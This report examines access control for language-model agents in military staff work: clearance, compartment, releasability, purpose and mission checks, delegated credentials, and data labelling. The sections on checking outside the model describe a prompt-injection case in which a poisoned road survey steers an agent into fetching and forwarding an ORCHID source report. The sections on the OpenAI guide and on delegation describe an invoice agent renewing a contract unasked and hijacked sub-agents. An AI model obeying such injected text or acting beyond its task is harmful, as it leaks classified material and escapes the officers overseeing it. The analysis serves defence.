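# Authorising the tool calls of language-model agents in defence decision support: clearance, purpose and mission checks

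## Decision-support agents and the rules for classified information

Military staffs have begun to use language models for part of the desk work before a decision, such as finding relevant reports, querying databases, comparing routes and drafting the brief. An agent is a language model that works in a loop, requesting an operation, reading the result and then choosing the next request. Much of the material such an agent would need is classified, and rules govern who may see it, which allies may receive it and what they may use it for. Most of these rules were written for human readers. Authorising an agent's tool calls means applying the same rules to every search, query and message the agent requests, before the operation runs.

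### The agent loop

A language model on its own turns text into text. In *A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making*, Braga, Barbieri and colleagues (2026) describe systems up to about 2022 as mostly passive in this sense, with one input, one output and no tools. An agent adds ordinary software around the model, and the model and software run alternately.

1. The software places the user's request in the model's context (the text the model has before it when it writes), together with a description of the available tools.
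2. The model writes either a final answer or a tool call, which is a structured request to run a named operation with given arguments, such as a report search with the query "bridges, northern route".
3. The software runs the operation and adds the result to the context.
4. The model reads the longer context and writes its next tool call, and so on until it produces an answer or a person stops it.

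The model can access the database only by writing requests for other software to carry out, so that software could block any request before running it. Each result is added to the model's context, which by the tenth step holds nine earlier results, wherever they came from.

The user sets the goal, but the agent chooses which documents to open. Davidovic (2026), in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, calls this property initiative. An agent that judges its information insufficient can task another sensor or query another source without going back to the operator. Davidovic is concerned with lethal targeting, where she thinks initiative leaves human judgement without content. For access control, the more mundane consequence is that an agent can open a file without anyone with a clearance having decided to open it.

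### What defence staffs use agents for

The United States has published the most about its own deployments. On 9 December 2025, its Defense Department, which the Trump administration has renamed the Department of War, opened GenAI.mil, a platform for commercial models. The launch release, the Department of War's *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform* (2025), named Google's Gemini for Government as the first model and advertised document retrieval and "agentic workflows". The platform handles controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not classified, and is certified for Impact Level 5 on the department's scale for cloud systems. Level 6 covers secret data, and level 7 is a semi-official name for the tier above. OpenAI's ChatGPT Mil, which the department added on 31 August 2026, was also for controlled unclassified information at level 5, according to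 Military Times' *The military's ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon's GenAI platform* (2026).

Uptake has been quick. Harper (2026), in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*, reported from a conference of defence officials that by September 2026 some 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used GenAI.mil, about half a million of them nearly every day. It is less clear how many agents they run. Harper repeats an official's figure of 100,000 from earlier in the year, while a department press release of 1 May put it at "hundreds of thousands". One official complained to Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, that GenAI.mil had no interface for other software to call and that "I can't build agents" there, yet the same article includes a photograph of the platform's task force teaching sailors to build agents.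 Most likely, people use "agent" to mean different things, and many of the counted agents are closer to a saved set of instructions than to a program with access to other systems.

In May 2026 the department announced agreements with eight companies to deploy their models on classified networks, at levels 6 and 7. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) noted that the announcements gave no date for availability, and DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* (2026) could not establish which of the eight already had full authorisation. In September a deputy under secretary, James Mazol, still spoke of the secret and top-secret networks in the future tense.

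Language models had nonetheless reached classified work by another route. Maven Smart System, which Palantir builds and US commands use for intelligence and targeting, ran on Anthropic's Claude until the department fell out with Anthropic early in 2026. By September about 90% of classified work had moved to other vendors' models. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, drawing partly on unpublished Palantir documents, lists two Maven components that handle such work: an Agent Studio, which gives users assistants equipped with their organisation's own data and tools, and a "machine-assisted disclosure" portal, which processes requests to share intelligence with foreign partners and sends out the releasable products. One command's Maven installation drew on 179 data sources in 2024.

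Two further programmes continue this trend. In March 2025 the department awarded the Thunderforge prototype, which is meant to draft operation plans and wargame them with agents, to Scale AI, Anduril and Microsoft. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) lists the Indo-Pacific and European commands as its first users. Agent Network, which the department unveiled on 25 June 2026 according to the trade outlet MeriTalk, is more ambitious. According to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, its agents "continuously scan defense intelligence and operational systems" and present options to commanders within seconds.

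That release assures readers that the agents do not select or strike targets and that commanders make every decision, but it does not explain how the department will authorise the scanning. In Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'*, a defence intelligence security official outside the programme said of agents in general that tracking how every one performs is a major challenge, and thought that governing all of them would be nearly impossible.

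### The vocabulary of classified information

A clearance is the highest level of classified information that an authority has approved a person to see. The levels are ranked, and in the American scheme they rise from confidential to secret to top secret, with unclassified below. A compartment is a named subset of classified information that needs separate approval, whatever the person's clearance. Someone with a top-secret clearance but no approval for a compartment may not open even a secret document inside it.

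Under the need-to-know rule, even a cleared person may see information only if their duties require it. Releasability defines which nations or organisations may receive a piece of information. In a coalition headquarters, it often matters more than the classification level, because officers at neighbouring desks may hold equal clearances from different governments.

Software cannot examine an officer's duties to establish need-to-know, so it needs proxies. One is the purpose of use, the declared reason for a request, which a system compares with the data's permitted purposes. The other is the mission context, meaning the operation, area, role and time window to which the request belongs. Both proxies require the data to carry a label, a machine-readable marking that here gives its classification level, compartments, releasability and permitted purposes.

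### No read up, no write down

The standard formal treatment began with Bell and LaPadula (1973), in *Secure Computer Systems*, a report for the American research organisation MITRE. They defined a compromise as access to information by someone with an inappropriate clearance or without a need-to-know. They also made a choice that turns out to suit agents rather well. The active parties in their model are processes, programs in execution, which they asked the reader to consider "surrogates for the users". Each process has a level and a set of need-to-know categories, and so does each file. (Their gloss on the categories includes "project numbers", which is close to a mission. A project number on an account stays there until an administrator removes it, though, whereas a mission window closes by itself.)

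Comparing two labels takes one relation, dominance. Label X dominates label Y if X's level is at least as high as Y's and X's compartments include all of Y's. In an example from Sandhu (1993), in *Lattice-Based Access Control Models*, top secret with category A dominates secret with category A. It neither dominates nor is dominated by secret with category B, because a higher level does not make up for a missing category. The Bell-LaPadula model in its developed form then has two mandatory rules:

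- No read up: a process may read a file only if the process's label dominates the file's.
- No write down: a process may write to a file only if the file's label dominates the process's.

The first rule is common sense. The second, which restricts writing, is less obvious, but it is needed because programs can do more than their users know. Cryptosmith's *MLS Introduction* recounts how, on early shared computers, a user with a low clearance could trick a top-secret user into running a Trojan horse, a program with a hidden function. The program ran with the victim's access, so it could read a top-secret file and copy the contents to a place where the attacker could read them. Every read was permitted, so only a restriction on writing could have stopped the theft.

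The restriction is stricter for programs than for people. Sandhu distinguishes the user, a human being, from the subject, a process running on that user's behalf. In Sandhu's example, John, who has a top-secret clearance, logs in at the secret level, so his programs in that session can write secret files but cannot read top-secret ones. Because nobody knows in general what a program does with its input, Sandhu assumes that information flows from anything a process reads to anything it writes whenever such a flow is possible.

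Organisations sometimes have to move information downwards or sideways. The model allows this through trusted processes that are exempt from the second rule. Such a move needs what this report calls a release decision, which is an authorised decision to let information go to a recipient whom its label would otherwise exclude. The research literature calls this declassification.

### The access rule and a worked example

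Suppose two officers in a fictional coalition are planning a resupply mission that is valid for 48 hours. Major Adams, from nation A, holds a SECRET clearance with approval for a compartment called ORCHID. Captain Berg, from nation B, also holds SECRET but has no compartment. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, made ammunition resupply one of two case studies of where AI decision support could save staff time, so the example is realistic. The officers share an agent with three tools: `search_reports` finds and returns records, `plan_route` computes a route, and `send_brief` sends a text to a named recipient. The agent acts for one officer per request, and that officer is the user in the rule below.

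The agent may read a record for a user if all five of these conditions hold:

1. level(user) ≥ level(data)
2. compartments(data) ⊆ compartments(user), that is, the user has approval for every compartment on the record
3. nation(user) is in releasability(data)
4. the declared purpose is among the permitted purposes of the data
5. the mission is active

Conditions 1 and 2 together are "no read up". The third adds the coalition, and the last two do duty for need-to-know. Applied to four records, with resupply planning as the declared purpose and the mission still inside its 48 hours, the rule gives these answers:

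| Record | Level and compartment | Releasable to | Permitted purposes | Adams may read? | Berg may read? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D1, road survey | CONFIDENTIAL | A, B, C | resupply planning, medical support | Yes | Yes |
| D2, threat report | SECRET | A, B | resupply planning | Yes | Yes |
| D3, source report | SECRET, ORCHID | A | resupply planning | Yes | No: no ORCHID approval, and nation B is not on the list |
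| D4, medical roster | CONFIDENTIAL | A, B, C | medical support | No: wrong purpose | No: wrong purpose |

None of the three refusals is due to the clearance level. This is an accident of the example, but the same thing happens on real networks. Many run in system-high mode, where every user is cleared for everything on the network but has a need-to-know for only some of it. Condition 1 is always true on such a network, so a system that checked only clearances would never refuse anyone.

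Berg fails on D3 for two reasons, so an ORCHID approval alone would not give Berg access. Both officers have the level and nationality for D4, the medical roster, but are refused it because of purpose. If either declared medical support as the purpose, and the mission covered that purpose, conditions 1 to 5 would all hold for D4. D2 and D3 would then be refused, since their labels permit resupply planning only. The purpose condition is therefore only as reliable as the officer's declaration. After the 48 hours, condition 5 fails and every answer in the table becomes no, including the one for the road survey.

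The rule governs reading. It does not settle what the agent may write afterwards, or to whom.

### Why an agent strains the rules

Adams asks the agent for a safe route and a short brief that Berg can work from. The agent searches and retrieves D1, D2 and D3, all of which it is permitted to read because it acts for Adams. It calls `plan_route`, drafts a brief recommending the southern road, and requests `send_brief` with Berg as the recipient. Suppose D3 contains a source's warning about the northern bridge. The recommendation could then be based on D3 even if the brief includes none of its text.

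Under strict Bell-LaPadula, no session setting lets Adams's agent both read the source report (D3) and write the brief. If the session runs at SECRET with ORCHID, the agent can read D3 but cannot send Berg anything, not even a sentence copied from the road survey, which Berg could open himself. If it runs at SECRET without ORCHID, the agent can write to Berg but cannot read D3, and might recommend the northern bridge.

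Staffs could work under these rules because an officer judged what could pass from the documents she read into the messages she wrote. Adams would read D3, close it, decide what the warning allowed her to say, and write to Berg from D1 and D2. Governments vet and train officers to make that judgement and can punish them if they make it badly. An agent does both the reading and the writing, with no officer's judgement in between, and there is no comparable reason to trust the model to make that judgement. A reviewer also cannot reliably work out afterwards which of thirty records in the agent's context shaped a given sentence.

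Bell and LaPadula's theory formally needs no revision for agents, because an agent is a process of the kind they had in mind as a surrogate. Sandhu's worst-case assumption fits a language model better than it fits most programs, since a model can carry anything it has read into anything it writes. In practice, the assumption seldom causes much trouble with an ordinary document viewer, which reads but does not compose, but with an agent it applies to every session and blocks the work people wanted the agent for.

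Agents make the problem worse in three ways. First, they combine sources. One paragraph may draw on records with four different labels, and it has no label of its own until some component computes one. The combined label of everything the model has read so far in a session is called the context label. Second, agents paraphrase, so a filter that looks for classification markings or copied passages in the output will miss reworded material. Third, they write far more often than their users notice, because each tool call writes its arguments to the system that runs the tool. If `plan_route` runs on a less protected system, a request to avoid a particular bridge between two particular hours itself discloses information to that system.

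### Checking outside the model

Putting a rule in the agent's instructions, such as "do not show ORCHID material to nation B", is easy but does not reliably enforce it. A language model receives its instructions and the documents it retrieves as one stream of text, and no firm boundary inside the model stops it from treating the documents as instructions. Prompt injection is text in a document or tool result that the model wrongly treats as an instruction. For example, someone able to edit the road survey could add a line telling any assistant that reads it to look up source reports for the area and append them to its next message. A model might follow that line, whereas an officer would find it odd and report it.

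So the decision belongs in a policy checker, which is software outside the model that decides whether a call is allowed. Standards documents call it the policy decision point. It bases its decision on the user's verified attributes, the data's label, the declared purpose and the mission, none of which are changed by a persuasive sentence in a retrieved report. The enforcement point is where the software holds a call until the policy checker has decided. It sits between steps 2 and 3 of the agent loop, after the model has written its request and before anything has run. If the call is not allowed, the software returns a refusal to the model instead of the data.

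This arrangement limits what an injection can do but does not stop every attack. The poisoned road survey cannot make Berg's agent open D3, because the checker would refuse the call however the survey had affected the model's output. But Adams may read D3, so the injected search passes all five conditions when Adams's agent makes it, and the attack then succeeds unless something stops `send_brief`. This is the Trojan horse again, except that the attacker only needs to put a sentence in a file, rather than get a program onto the victim's machine.

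Braga and colleagues at Brazil's Aeronautics Institute of Technology have published one of the fuller attempts to fit such protections into a military design, which they propose for all three Brazilian armed services. A coordinating agent splits a request into subtasks and passes them to specialised agents, each with access to a restricted set of tools and data. A human must approve any recommendation that could affect operational or weapon systems, and the design excludes autonomous offensive action. To recommend a resupply route, for example, the agent consults maps, weather forecasts and risk-area reports, then sets out the advantages and risks of each option.

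They tie an agent's access to how it is used, citing need-to-know and least privilege. An administrative agent may query non-sensitive logistics and finance data fairly freely. A strategic agent has access to consolidated intelligence but may only produce analyses. An operational agent draws on command-and-control data for the theatre and proposes courses of action for the commander's approval. A tactical agent may receive live sensor data but may only issue alerts and suggestions. The technical safeguards include isolating untrusted sources so that their text cannot change the agent's behaviour, accepting commands only from authenticated members of the chain of command, and watching for drift away from the authorised task. Work they cite on systems where several agents exchange messages supports this emphasis on safeguards, as attacks succeeded up to 100% of the time against implementations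 without adequate ones.

The four tiers are a sensible start, but they are coarse. They sort agents by the kind of work they do, and Adams and Berg are doing the same work, at the same tier, with the same agent. The tiers therefore don't distinguish the officer who may read D3 from the one who may not, which requires labels on the records and a check on each call. Braga and colleagues have not built a prototype, but they describe how they would test one in a simulated joint exercise, by counting successful injections and detected task drift and measuring the time that human approval adds.

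## Tying each call to a person's authority

The access rule for Adams and Berg starts with a user's clearance, compartments and nationality. But the reports database receives its requests from a program, so each request must include proof of which officer it is made for. Designers can provide this proof in three ways, and who gets the source report D3 depends on which one they choose.

### Three ways to give an agent access

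The easiest option is a shared service account. The agent logs in to the database under its own name, with enough rights to serve everyone who might use the agent. Because it serves Adams as well as Berg, its account needs ORCHID approval.

Alternatively, the agent can use the user's own permissions. It presents the token (a signed digital pass) that Adams received at login, and the database treats the agent as Adams. *AI Identity* (2026), a review of identity standards for agents, calls this impersonation and argues that it destroys accountability because the log no longer separates what Adams did from what the agent did.

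The remaining design gives the agent its own identity and puts the names of both the user and the agent on every request. The policy checker allows a call only if both have the right to make it.

| Design | Adams asks for D3 | Berg asks for D3 | Name in the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared service account | Allowed | Allowed | The agent |
| User's permissions passed on | Allowed | Refused | The user |
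| Separate agent identity, intersected | Allowed if the agent also has ORCHID approval | Refused | Both |

The second and third designs both refuse Berg, but they differ in what else the agent can do. An agent with all of Adams's permissions has many rights that have nothing to do with resupply. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for corporate security chiefs, gives the example of an invoice-processing agent that finds a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that invoice processing can continue. The vendor and amount may be within the agent's limits, but a renewal commits the company to a contract, and nobody gave the agent that task. OpenAI therefore recommends limiting an agent's authority to its task and requiring separate approval for anything else. The guide offers no test results, but its reasoning also applies to a headquarters.

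### The confused deputy

The flaw in the shared account has been known since at least 1988, when Hardy told a "nearly true story" in *The Confused Deputy* about Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates users' code, kept usage statistics in a protected directory, and the company had given it permission to write there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user gave the name of the billing file, which was in the same directory. The user had no right to overwrite that file but the compiler did, so the operating system let the compiler destroy the billing records.

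Hardy argued that the compiler had authority from two sources, the user and its own licence, and no way to indicate which it was using for a given file. Tymshare added a command for switching between the two, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are tokens that identify a file and authorise the holder to use it. The user would pass the compiler a capability for the output file, so someone without a capability for the billing file could not direct output there.

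An agent that uses a shared account is the same kind of deputy. Suppose Berg asks for everything known about the northern bridge. The agent searches with an account that has ORCHID approval, because Adams needs it, and the database returns D3. Berg did not attack the system and may not realise that the warning came from an ORCHID source.

Passing on the user's permissions fixes this, since Berg's searches would then run with Berg's rights. But the poisoned road survey could still make Adams's agent fetch D3. Limiting the agent to its own rights and its task reduces what such an attack can reach. It does not help if the attacker wants something the task already allows, such as D3, which Adams needs for route planning.

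### From login to credential

After Adams logs in, an identity service looks up Adams's clearance, compartments and nationality in the records of the authorities that maintain them. These facts cannot come from the agent. The DoW CIO's *DoW ICAM Workflow Implementation Guide* (2026) sets out how this should work for access requests to American defence systems. (ICAM is identity, credential and access management.) The system takes the user's current post from a personnel repository and the clearance from the background-investigation system, and halts the request if something essential is missing. The CIO does not allow "cached compliance states", such as a result saved last month, and wants the attributes checked again throughout the session.

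The department is some way from that goal. The CIO expects most decisions to depend on roles until the department has richer attributes and common standards for tagging data. The guide also lists non-human identities, which would include agents, among the cases that need closer evaluation.

Berg's record is harder to reach because nation B granted the clearance and keeps the record. Nation A's service must either query nation B's service or accept a signed statement from it, which may be out of date.

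The identity service then issues a credential for this one task. In OpenAI's version, the user's request creates a task token bound to that user and to the running agent, and the software exchanges it for narrower, short-lived credentials, each for a particular resource and action. Silverlock, in *The Agent Access Model*, a proposal published by the network company Cloudflare, boils the contents down to agent X, acting for person H, to do task T. Adams's credential might contain:

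- **User:** Major Adams, nation A, SECRET, ORCHID
- **Agent:** planning agent, SECRET, ORCHID
- **Task:** resupply planning, with the mission's identifier
- **Expiry:** ten minutes after issue

The web standard OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange has separate fields for the user and for whoever acts on the user's behalf. It does not define the kind of task limit that Silverlock requires, so each designer has to add one. Silverlock also ties the credential to a secret key held by the software around the model. A thief who copies the credential cannot use it without the key, and an injected instruction cannot make the model reveal the key because the model never receives it.

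Silverlock's scheme assumes one authority per task, fixed before the agent starts, and the proposal describes agents shared by several people as an unsolved problem. If an agent uses one person's rights to produce an answer and stores it, giving that answer to somebody else is already a breach. The agent that Adams and Berg share acts for one officer per request, which avoids this problem only if nothing from Adams's session remains when Berg's begins. It would be more cautious to let a shared session use only what both officers may read, but then Adams would lose access to D3 as soon as Berg joined.

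### Passing authority to sub-agents

An agent can hand part of a job to another agent. Adams's planning agent might ask a terrain sub-agent to compare the two bridges, and the sub-agent would then run its own searches. Giving the sub-agent the planning agent's credential unchanged would be careless. Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, examined three popular frameworks for building agents, running a scenario on LangGraph and inspecting the code of CrewAI and AutoGen. They found that none has a built-in limit on what a sub-agent may do. They also read the specification of the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. The protocol restricts each token to one server but does not reduce rights when one agent delegates to another.

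Token Exchange can record who delegated to whom, but *Bounded Agents* (2026) points out that recording a chain of delegation is different from reducing the authority at each step. The design in *AGENTCAP* (2026) reduces it by letting an agent give a sub-agent only a bounded portion of its own authority. The software rejects a request for more as malformed. To verify a token, the checker works back from the last sub-agent to the original grant. At every step it checks the signature, confirms that the rights have not widened, and looks for a revocation.

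In the worked example, the terrain sub-agent has SECRET approval but no compartments, perhaps because a contractor maintains it. The rights of the chain are then

rights(chain) = rights(Adams) ∩ rights(planning agent) ∩ rights(terrain sub-agent)

and for compartments this gives {ORCHID} ∩ {ORCHID} ∩ ∅ = ∅. D3 requires ORCHID, so condition 2 fails and the checker refuses the sub-agent's search, although Adams and the planning agent could both read the report. The sub-agent may still read D1 and D2 if nation A or B operates it. If nation C does, D2 is off limits as well.

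The refusal blocks only what the sub-agent itself requests. The planning agent has read D3 and writes the sub-agent's instructions, so it could include the bridge warning in them. Preventing this requires a check on the tool call that sends those instructions.

Dantuluri and Sundi also measured the effect of narrowing, using a small program that issues a reduced token at every step. Both work for VotalAI, which sells a product based on the same principles. They ran 2,000 random scenarios in a synthetic system with 8,100 possible actions. A hijacked sub-agent with the main agent's credential could perform all 8,100, while one with a reduced token could perform 1.5 on average. The contrast is less dramatic than it looks, because the larger figure is just the size of the system they built. It is more useful to know that the hijacked sub-agent stayed within its task, a limit that does not depend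 on the system's size. One attack succeeded, as they had expected, in which a thief used a stolen token by also presenting the sub-agent's own identity.

### Taking authority away

Suppose Adams leaves the post twelve hours into the mission. The DoW CIO gives administrators 24 hours from notification to disable a leaver's account. That is half the length of this mission, and an agent can make many calls in that time. If Adams only changes post or loses a clearance, the guide accepts that, for now, the change may only trigger an alert for manual review. This is hard to reconcile with the guide's demand for continuous checking.

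Short-lived credentials help because they expire even if nobody revokes them. If the credential lasts ten minutes and each renewal checks the record again, Adams's agent loses access to ORCHID material within ten minutes of the record changing. Its sub-agents lose access too, because under AGENTCAP a chain is valid only while every step in it is valid.

OpenAI advises security teams to treat stopping an agent and revoking its authority as separate steps. Another service may still hold a working token after a task ends, and cancelling a token does not stop work already under way. An official of the Army's identity programme told Federal News Network (2025) that the programme has a "kill switch" for user access because it manages all its users together. If the agent has already read D3, none of these measures removes it from the agent's context.

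### The NGC2 memo

Everything described so far depends on the platform checking users' rights. In September 2025, the US Army's prototype for Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) did not do this. NGC2 is the Army's programme to connect soldiers, sensors, vehicles and commanders through shared data. Anduril had won the prototype contract that July, with Palantir among its partners.

On 5 September Gabriele Chiulli, the Army technology official responsible for authorising the prototype, signed an internal memo calling it "very high risk". "We cannot control who sees what," Chiulli wrote (quoted in Stone, 2025, *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system 'very high risk'*, Reuters). Any authorised user could open every application and all the data, regardless of clearance or operational need, and the platform kept no log of what users did. It also hosted outside companies' applications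 that the Army had not assessed. One contained 25 high-severity flaws, and three others each had over 200 vulnerabilities awaiting assessment.

On such a platform Berg could have opened D3, and nobody could have found out afterwards. The fault lay in the platform and would have been just as serious with no agent connected. An agent would still have inherited it, because giving an agent its user's permissions doesn't restrict it when every user can open everything.

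The memo became public at the start of October, when Breaking Defense published Pomerleau's report, *Army says it's mitigated 'critical' cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*. Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's superior, told Reuters that the Army had fixed many of the problems within days or weeks and that he thought only one application still had vulnerabilities. Anduril called the memo "an outdated snapshot". Palantir said that none of the vulnerabilities found were in its own platform.

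Washington Technology's *Army to test next-gen C2 prototype for the second time* (2025) reports that Palmer Luckey, Anduril's founder, said the company had switched on features that its Lattice software already had but the first prototype lacked. He also said that whoever leaked the memo knew this. Mike Obadal, the Army's under secretary, objected to Chiulli's method, saying that officials should raise such concerns in conversation instead of writing memos.

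If the access controls existed but were off, as Luckey says, Chiulli described the prototype correctly, and the only dispute is over how long the fault lasted. It probably did not last long, since Army officials said a field test on 15 September went ahead without delay, according to dev.ua's *US Army finds critical cyber threats in Anduril and Palantir's NGC2*. Still, the assurances come from the Army and its contractors, and none of them describes a test in which a user without the right clearance tried and failed to open restricted data.

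By the summer of 2026 the Army had tightened its handling of applications. Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026) reports that, according to officials at a July exercise, every application now goes through code scans, a risk assessment and a technical review before soldiers use it. Monitoring tools had also automatically quarantined one application after it behaved unusually. These measures address Chiulli's complaint about unassessed software but do less to address the complaint about access, because scanning an application's code does not establish who can read what through it.

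Meanwhile the programme has grown. In June the Army put Anduril in charge of the common data layer, the shared data source for NGC2 applications (U.S. Army, *Army and industry align on common data baseline*, 2026). In October it awarded Anduril a contract worth up to $1.8 billion over five years, starting with extending that layer to I Corps in the Pacific (Lawrence, *Army awards Anduril contract worth up to $1.8B over five years*, 2026). The same month, nine companies won awards totalling $93.6 million to build applications (Ceder, *US Army taps 9 companies to build next-gen command and control software*, 2026).

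The Army hopes to equip 11 divisions and four corps by the end of fiscal year 2032. GAO's *Army Modernization* (2026) found that the Army had neither a detailed schedule nor an estimate of the full cost. The report also cites an Army evaluation of an exercise in early 2026 that integrated data with multinational partners. When partners are on the network, the platform has to check nationality as well as clearance.

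### DISA's search for an identity system

NGC2 is a single Army programme, whereas the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) is responsible for the whole department's identity service, up to the secret level. On 6 November 2026 DISA invited companies to propose a prototype replacement. Mitchell (2026), in *DISA shops for modernized identity prototype to support shift to zero-trust security*, lists the faults that DISA acknowledges: fragmented directories, older authorisation models that cannot evaluate users' attributes dynamically, and "severe latency" in FedHub, which lets users work beyond their own service's systems.

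The fault in the authorisation models is the most serious for agents, because a checker cannot respond to a lapsed ORCHID approval if it never rechecks the approval. Latency would also be a problem. Dantuluri and Sundi timed their own check at about 2.6 microseconds, but they ran it on a laptop and did not query a remote clearance database. If an agent made forty calls to prepare one brief and each needed a fresh lookup through FedHub, it would wait forty times. Looking up the attributes only when a credential is issued or renewed would reduce those waits, but changes would be detected a few minutes late.

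DISA wants the prototype to work on both the unclassified and the secret networks. It accepted proposals until 30 November and has until September 2027 to provide the department-wide service. The new system's detailed requirements are not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether DISA has asked for separate agent identities.

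## Labelling data and tools, and setting coalition limits

A credential shows who is making a request. The policy checker also needs the sensitivity of the requested data, which it reads from the data's label. If any field of that label is missing or wrong, the checker's decisions will be unreliable, no matter how well the identity service works.

### What needs a label

Agents seldom work with whole documents. They retrieve passages, query databases, send arguments to tools and write to people, so labelling only a document's cover is not enough.

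| Item | What its label records | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Document | The strictest handling that any part of it needs | D2, the threat report: SECRET, releasable to A and B |
| Paragraph | Its own handling | D2's opening paragraph on road closures: CONFIDENTIAL, releasable to A, B and C |
| Database row | The handling of one entry | One of nation B's convoys |
| Database column | The handling of one kind of fact | The source of each sighting: ORCHID |
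| Search chunk | The handling of the text it came from | A passage from D3 |
| Tool | The most sensitive input its host system may receive, and the nation that runs it | `plan_route`: SECRET, no compartments, run by A |
| Recipient | Clearance, compartments and nation | Captain Berg's mailbox |

Staffs already label paragraphs by hand. *Identification and Markings*, in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), sets out the American rules for this, which it calls portion marking. Each portion of a classified document, usually a paragraph but also a title, table or chart, begins with (TS), (S), (C) or (U). The highest portion sets the level of the whole document, but a secret bullet point does not change the level of its parent paragraph.

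Databases are harder to label because a cell belongs to a row and a column and needs the stricter handling of the two, but many databases label neither. If no mechanism can determine the true marking of a query result, the American rules set the default at the highest level in the database. They also require a warning that nobody may use the result as a source for marking another document. This is awkward for an agent that writes briefs from query results, because to mark a brief, somebody would have to look up each fact in a classification guide or ask the agency that owns the database.

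Even perfect row labels don't show when items that are unclassified separately become classified together. A convoy timetable, for example, can be classified even if each departure time in it is not. The rules allow for this, but an official has to decide that the combination is sensitive.

A tool needs a label because each call sends it data. The checker compares the label on the call's arguments with what the tool's host system may receive. The *REST Service Encoding Specification for Security Markings*, from the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), defines how to attach security markings to HTTP requests and responses. Many tool calls use HTTP, so a designer could use the same format to label the arguments and the result separately.

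*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) warns that an agent can acquire tools and data sources after its certification. The simplest protection is for the enforcement point to block calls to any unlabelled tool.

A shared mailbox or distribution list can receive only what every member may read. If an officer from nation C were added to a list that includes Berg, the agent could no longer send D2 to it. The checker has to look up the membership when the agent sends the message, because it may have changed since the agent last used the list.

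### Formats and binding

Each partner's software must be able to read the other partners' labels. NATO has two standardisation agreements for this: STANAG 4774 covers the syntax of a label, and STANAG 4778 covers binding the label to the data. NATO specifies security metadata in the 4774 format for every data asset in its shared data spaces. It also lists both standards in its profile for federated mission networks, which join the systems of several nations for an operation.

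A 4774 label combines a classification with categories that each security policy can define, according to Isode (2026), which sells software for such labels. ORCHID and the list of nations would both be categories. Permitted purposes could be another, provided every partner's software recognised it.

ODNI's *Information Security Marking Metadata* similarly defines machine-readable security markings for American intelligence data. It puts them in the same container as need-to-know attributes, which suits a rule that checks both.

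Binding determines whether the label stays with the data. NATO's *Metadata Binding Mechanism* (2017) covers mechanisms "of various types and strengths" and aims for consistent binding throughout the information's life and between organisations. A weak binding might be a field stored next to the text. Any program that copies the text can leave the field behind, and anyone who can edit the file can probably edit the label. In a strong binding, a digital signature covers the text and the label together, so software can detect a change to either.

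The strength matters more once an attacker has access to a file. Whoever poisoned the road survey by adding an instruction could also have typed "(U)" in front of a paragraph. The checker should therefore take labels from signed metadata and ignore any markings in the text.

### From document to search chunk

Search systems for language models usually cut documents into chunks, passages of perhaps a few hundred words, and index each one separately. A chunk is a new object. The signature on the original document does not cover it, and it has no label unless the indexing software writes one. The software can follow these rules:

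- A chunk from within one labelled paragraph takes that paragraph's label.
- A chunk that spans several paragraphs takes the highest level and all the compartments among them, and keeps only the nations and purposes that they have in common.
- A chunk from a document without paragraph labels takes the document's label.

Some systems apply the last rule to everything, which is safe but too strict. If every chunk of D2 has the document's label, an officer from nation C who is planning the same convoy cannot find the road closures, although nation A has cleared that paragraph for C. Cutting the text at a fixed length causes a milder version of the problem. A chunk that spans the opening paragraph and the next becomes SECRET and releasable only to A and B, so it is better to cut at paragraph breaks. Some indexing software also repeats the document's title in every chunk, so a classified title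 raises the level of them all.

The opposite fault, losing a label, is worse. If the software copies the text of D3 into the index without its label, Berg can search for the northern bridge and receive the source's warning, even though the original report in the archive is correctly marked and closed to Berg. The same can happen if nation A tightens a report's label after indexing, because the chunks keep the old one. If each chunk stores a reference to its source document, the checker can look up the current label.

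*A Simple Architecture for Enterprise Large Language Model Applications* (Özgür and Uygun, 2024) describes an early design for NATO use that filters searches by the user's role and clearance. The design gives every document exactly one level and has no field for releasability. Adams and Berg both hold SECRET, so only their roles could keep Berg away from D3. Administrators would need to create and maintain a separate role for each combination of compartment and nation.

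### Data without labels

The cautious way to treat unlabelled data is to assume it carries the strictest label on the system that holds it, release it to no other nation and queue it for a person to label. The American rule for query results is based on the same reasoning. American rules also keep information in old unmarked records classified if agencies created and protected it as classified under earlier orders.

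This default is easy to program backwards. Condition 2 requires the record's compartments to be a subset of the user's, and the empty set is a subset of every set. If D3 lost its compartment field and the software treated the gap as an empty set, every officer would pass condition 2. Treating a missing releasability list as empty has the opposite effect, because no nation is on an empty list, so everyone fails condition 3. The software must therefore distinguish a record with no compartments from one whose compartments nobody has entered.

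Strict treatment also makes the agent less useful. If half of an archive has no labels, the agent cannot search that half for most users, and staff will press for an exception. Automatic labelling is attractive because labelling the archive by hand could take years.

### The Pentagon's classification pilot

On 5 October 2026 the deputy defence secretary, Steve Feinberg, ordered the Pentagon to pilot AI-managed classification, according to *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (Lawrence, 2026). He gave the department six months to start a small deployment of the Automated Classification Management Environment (ACME), a set of AI-aided tools that the Air Force developed. The Air Force's top civilian official is to run the pilot.

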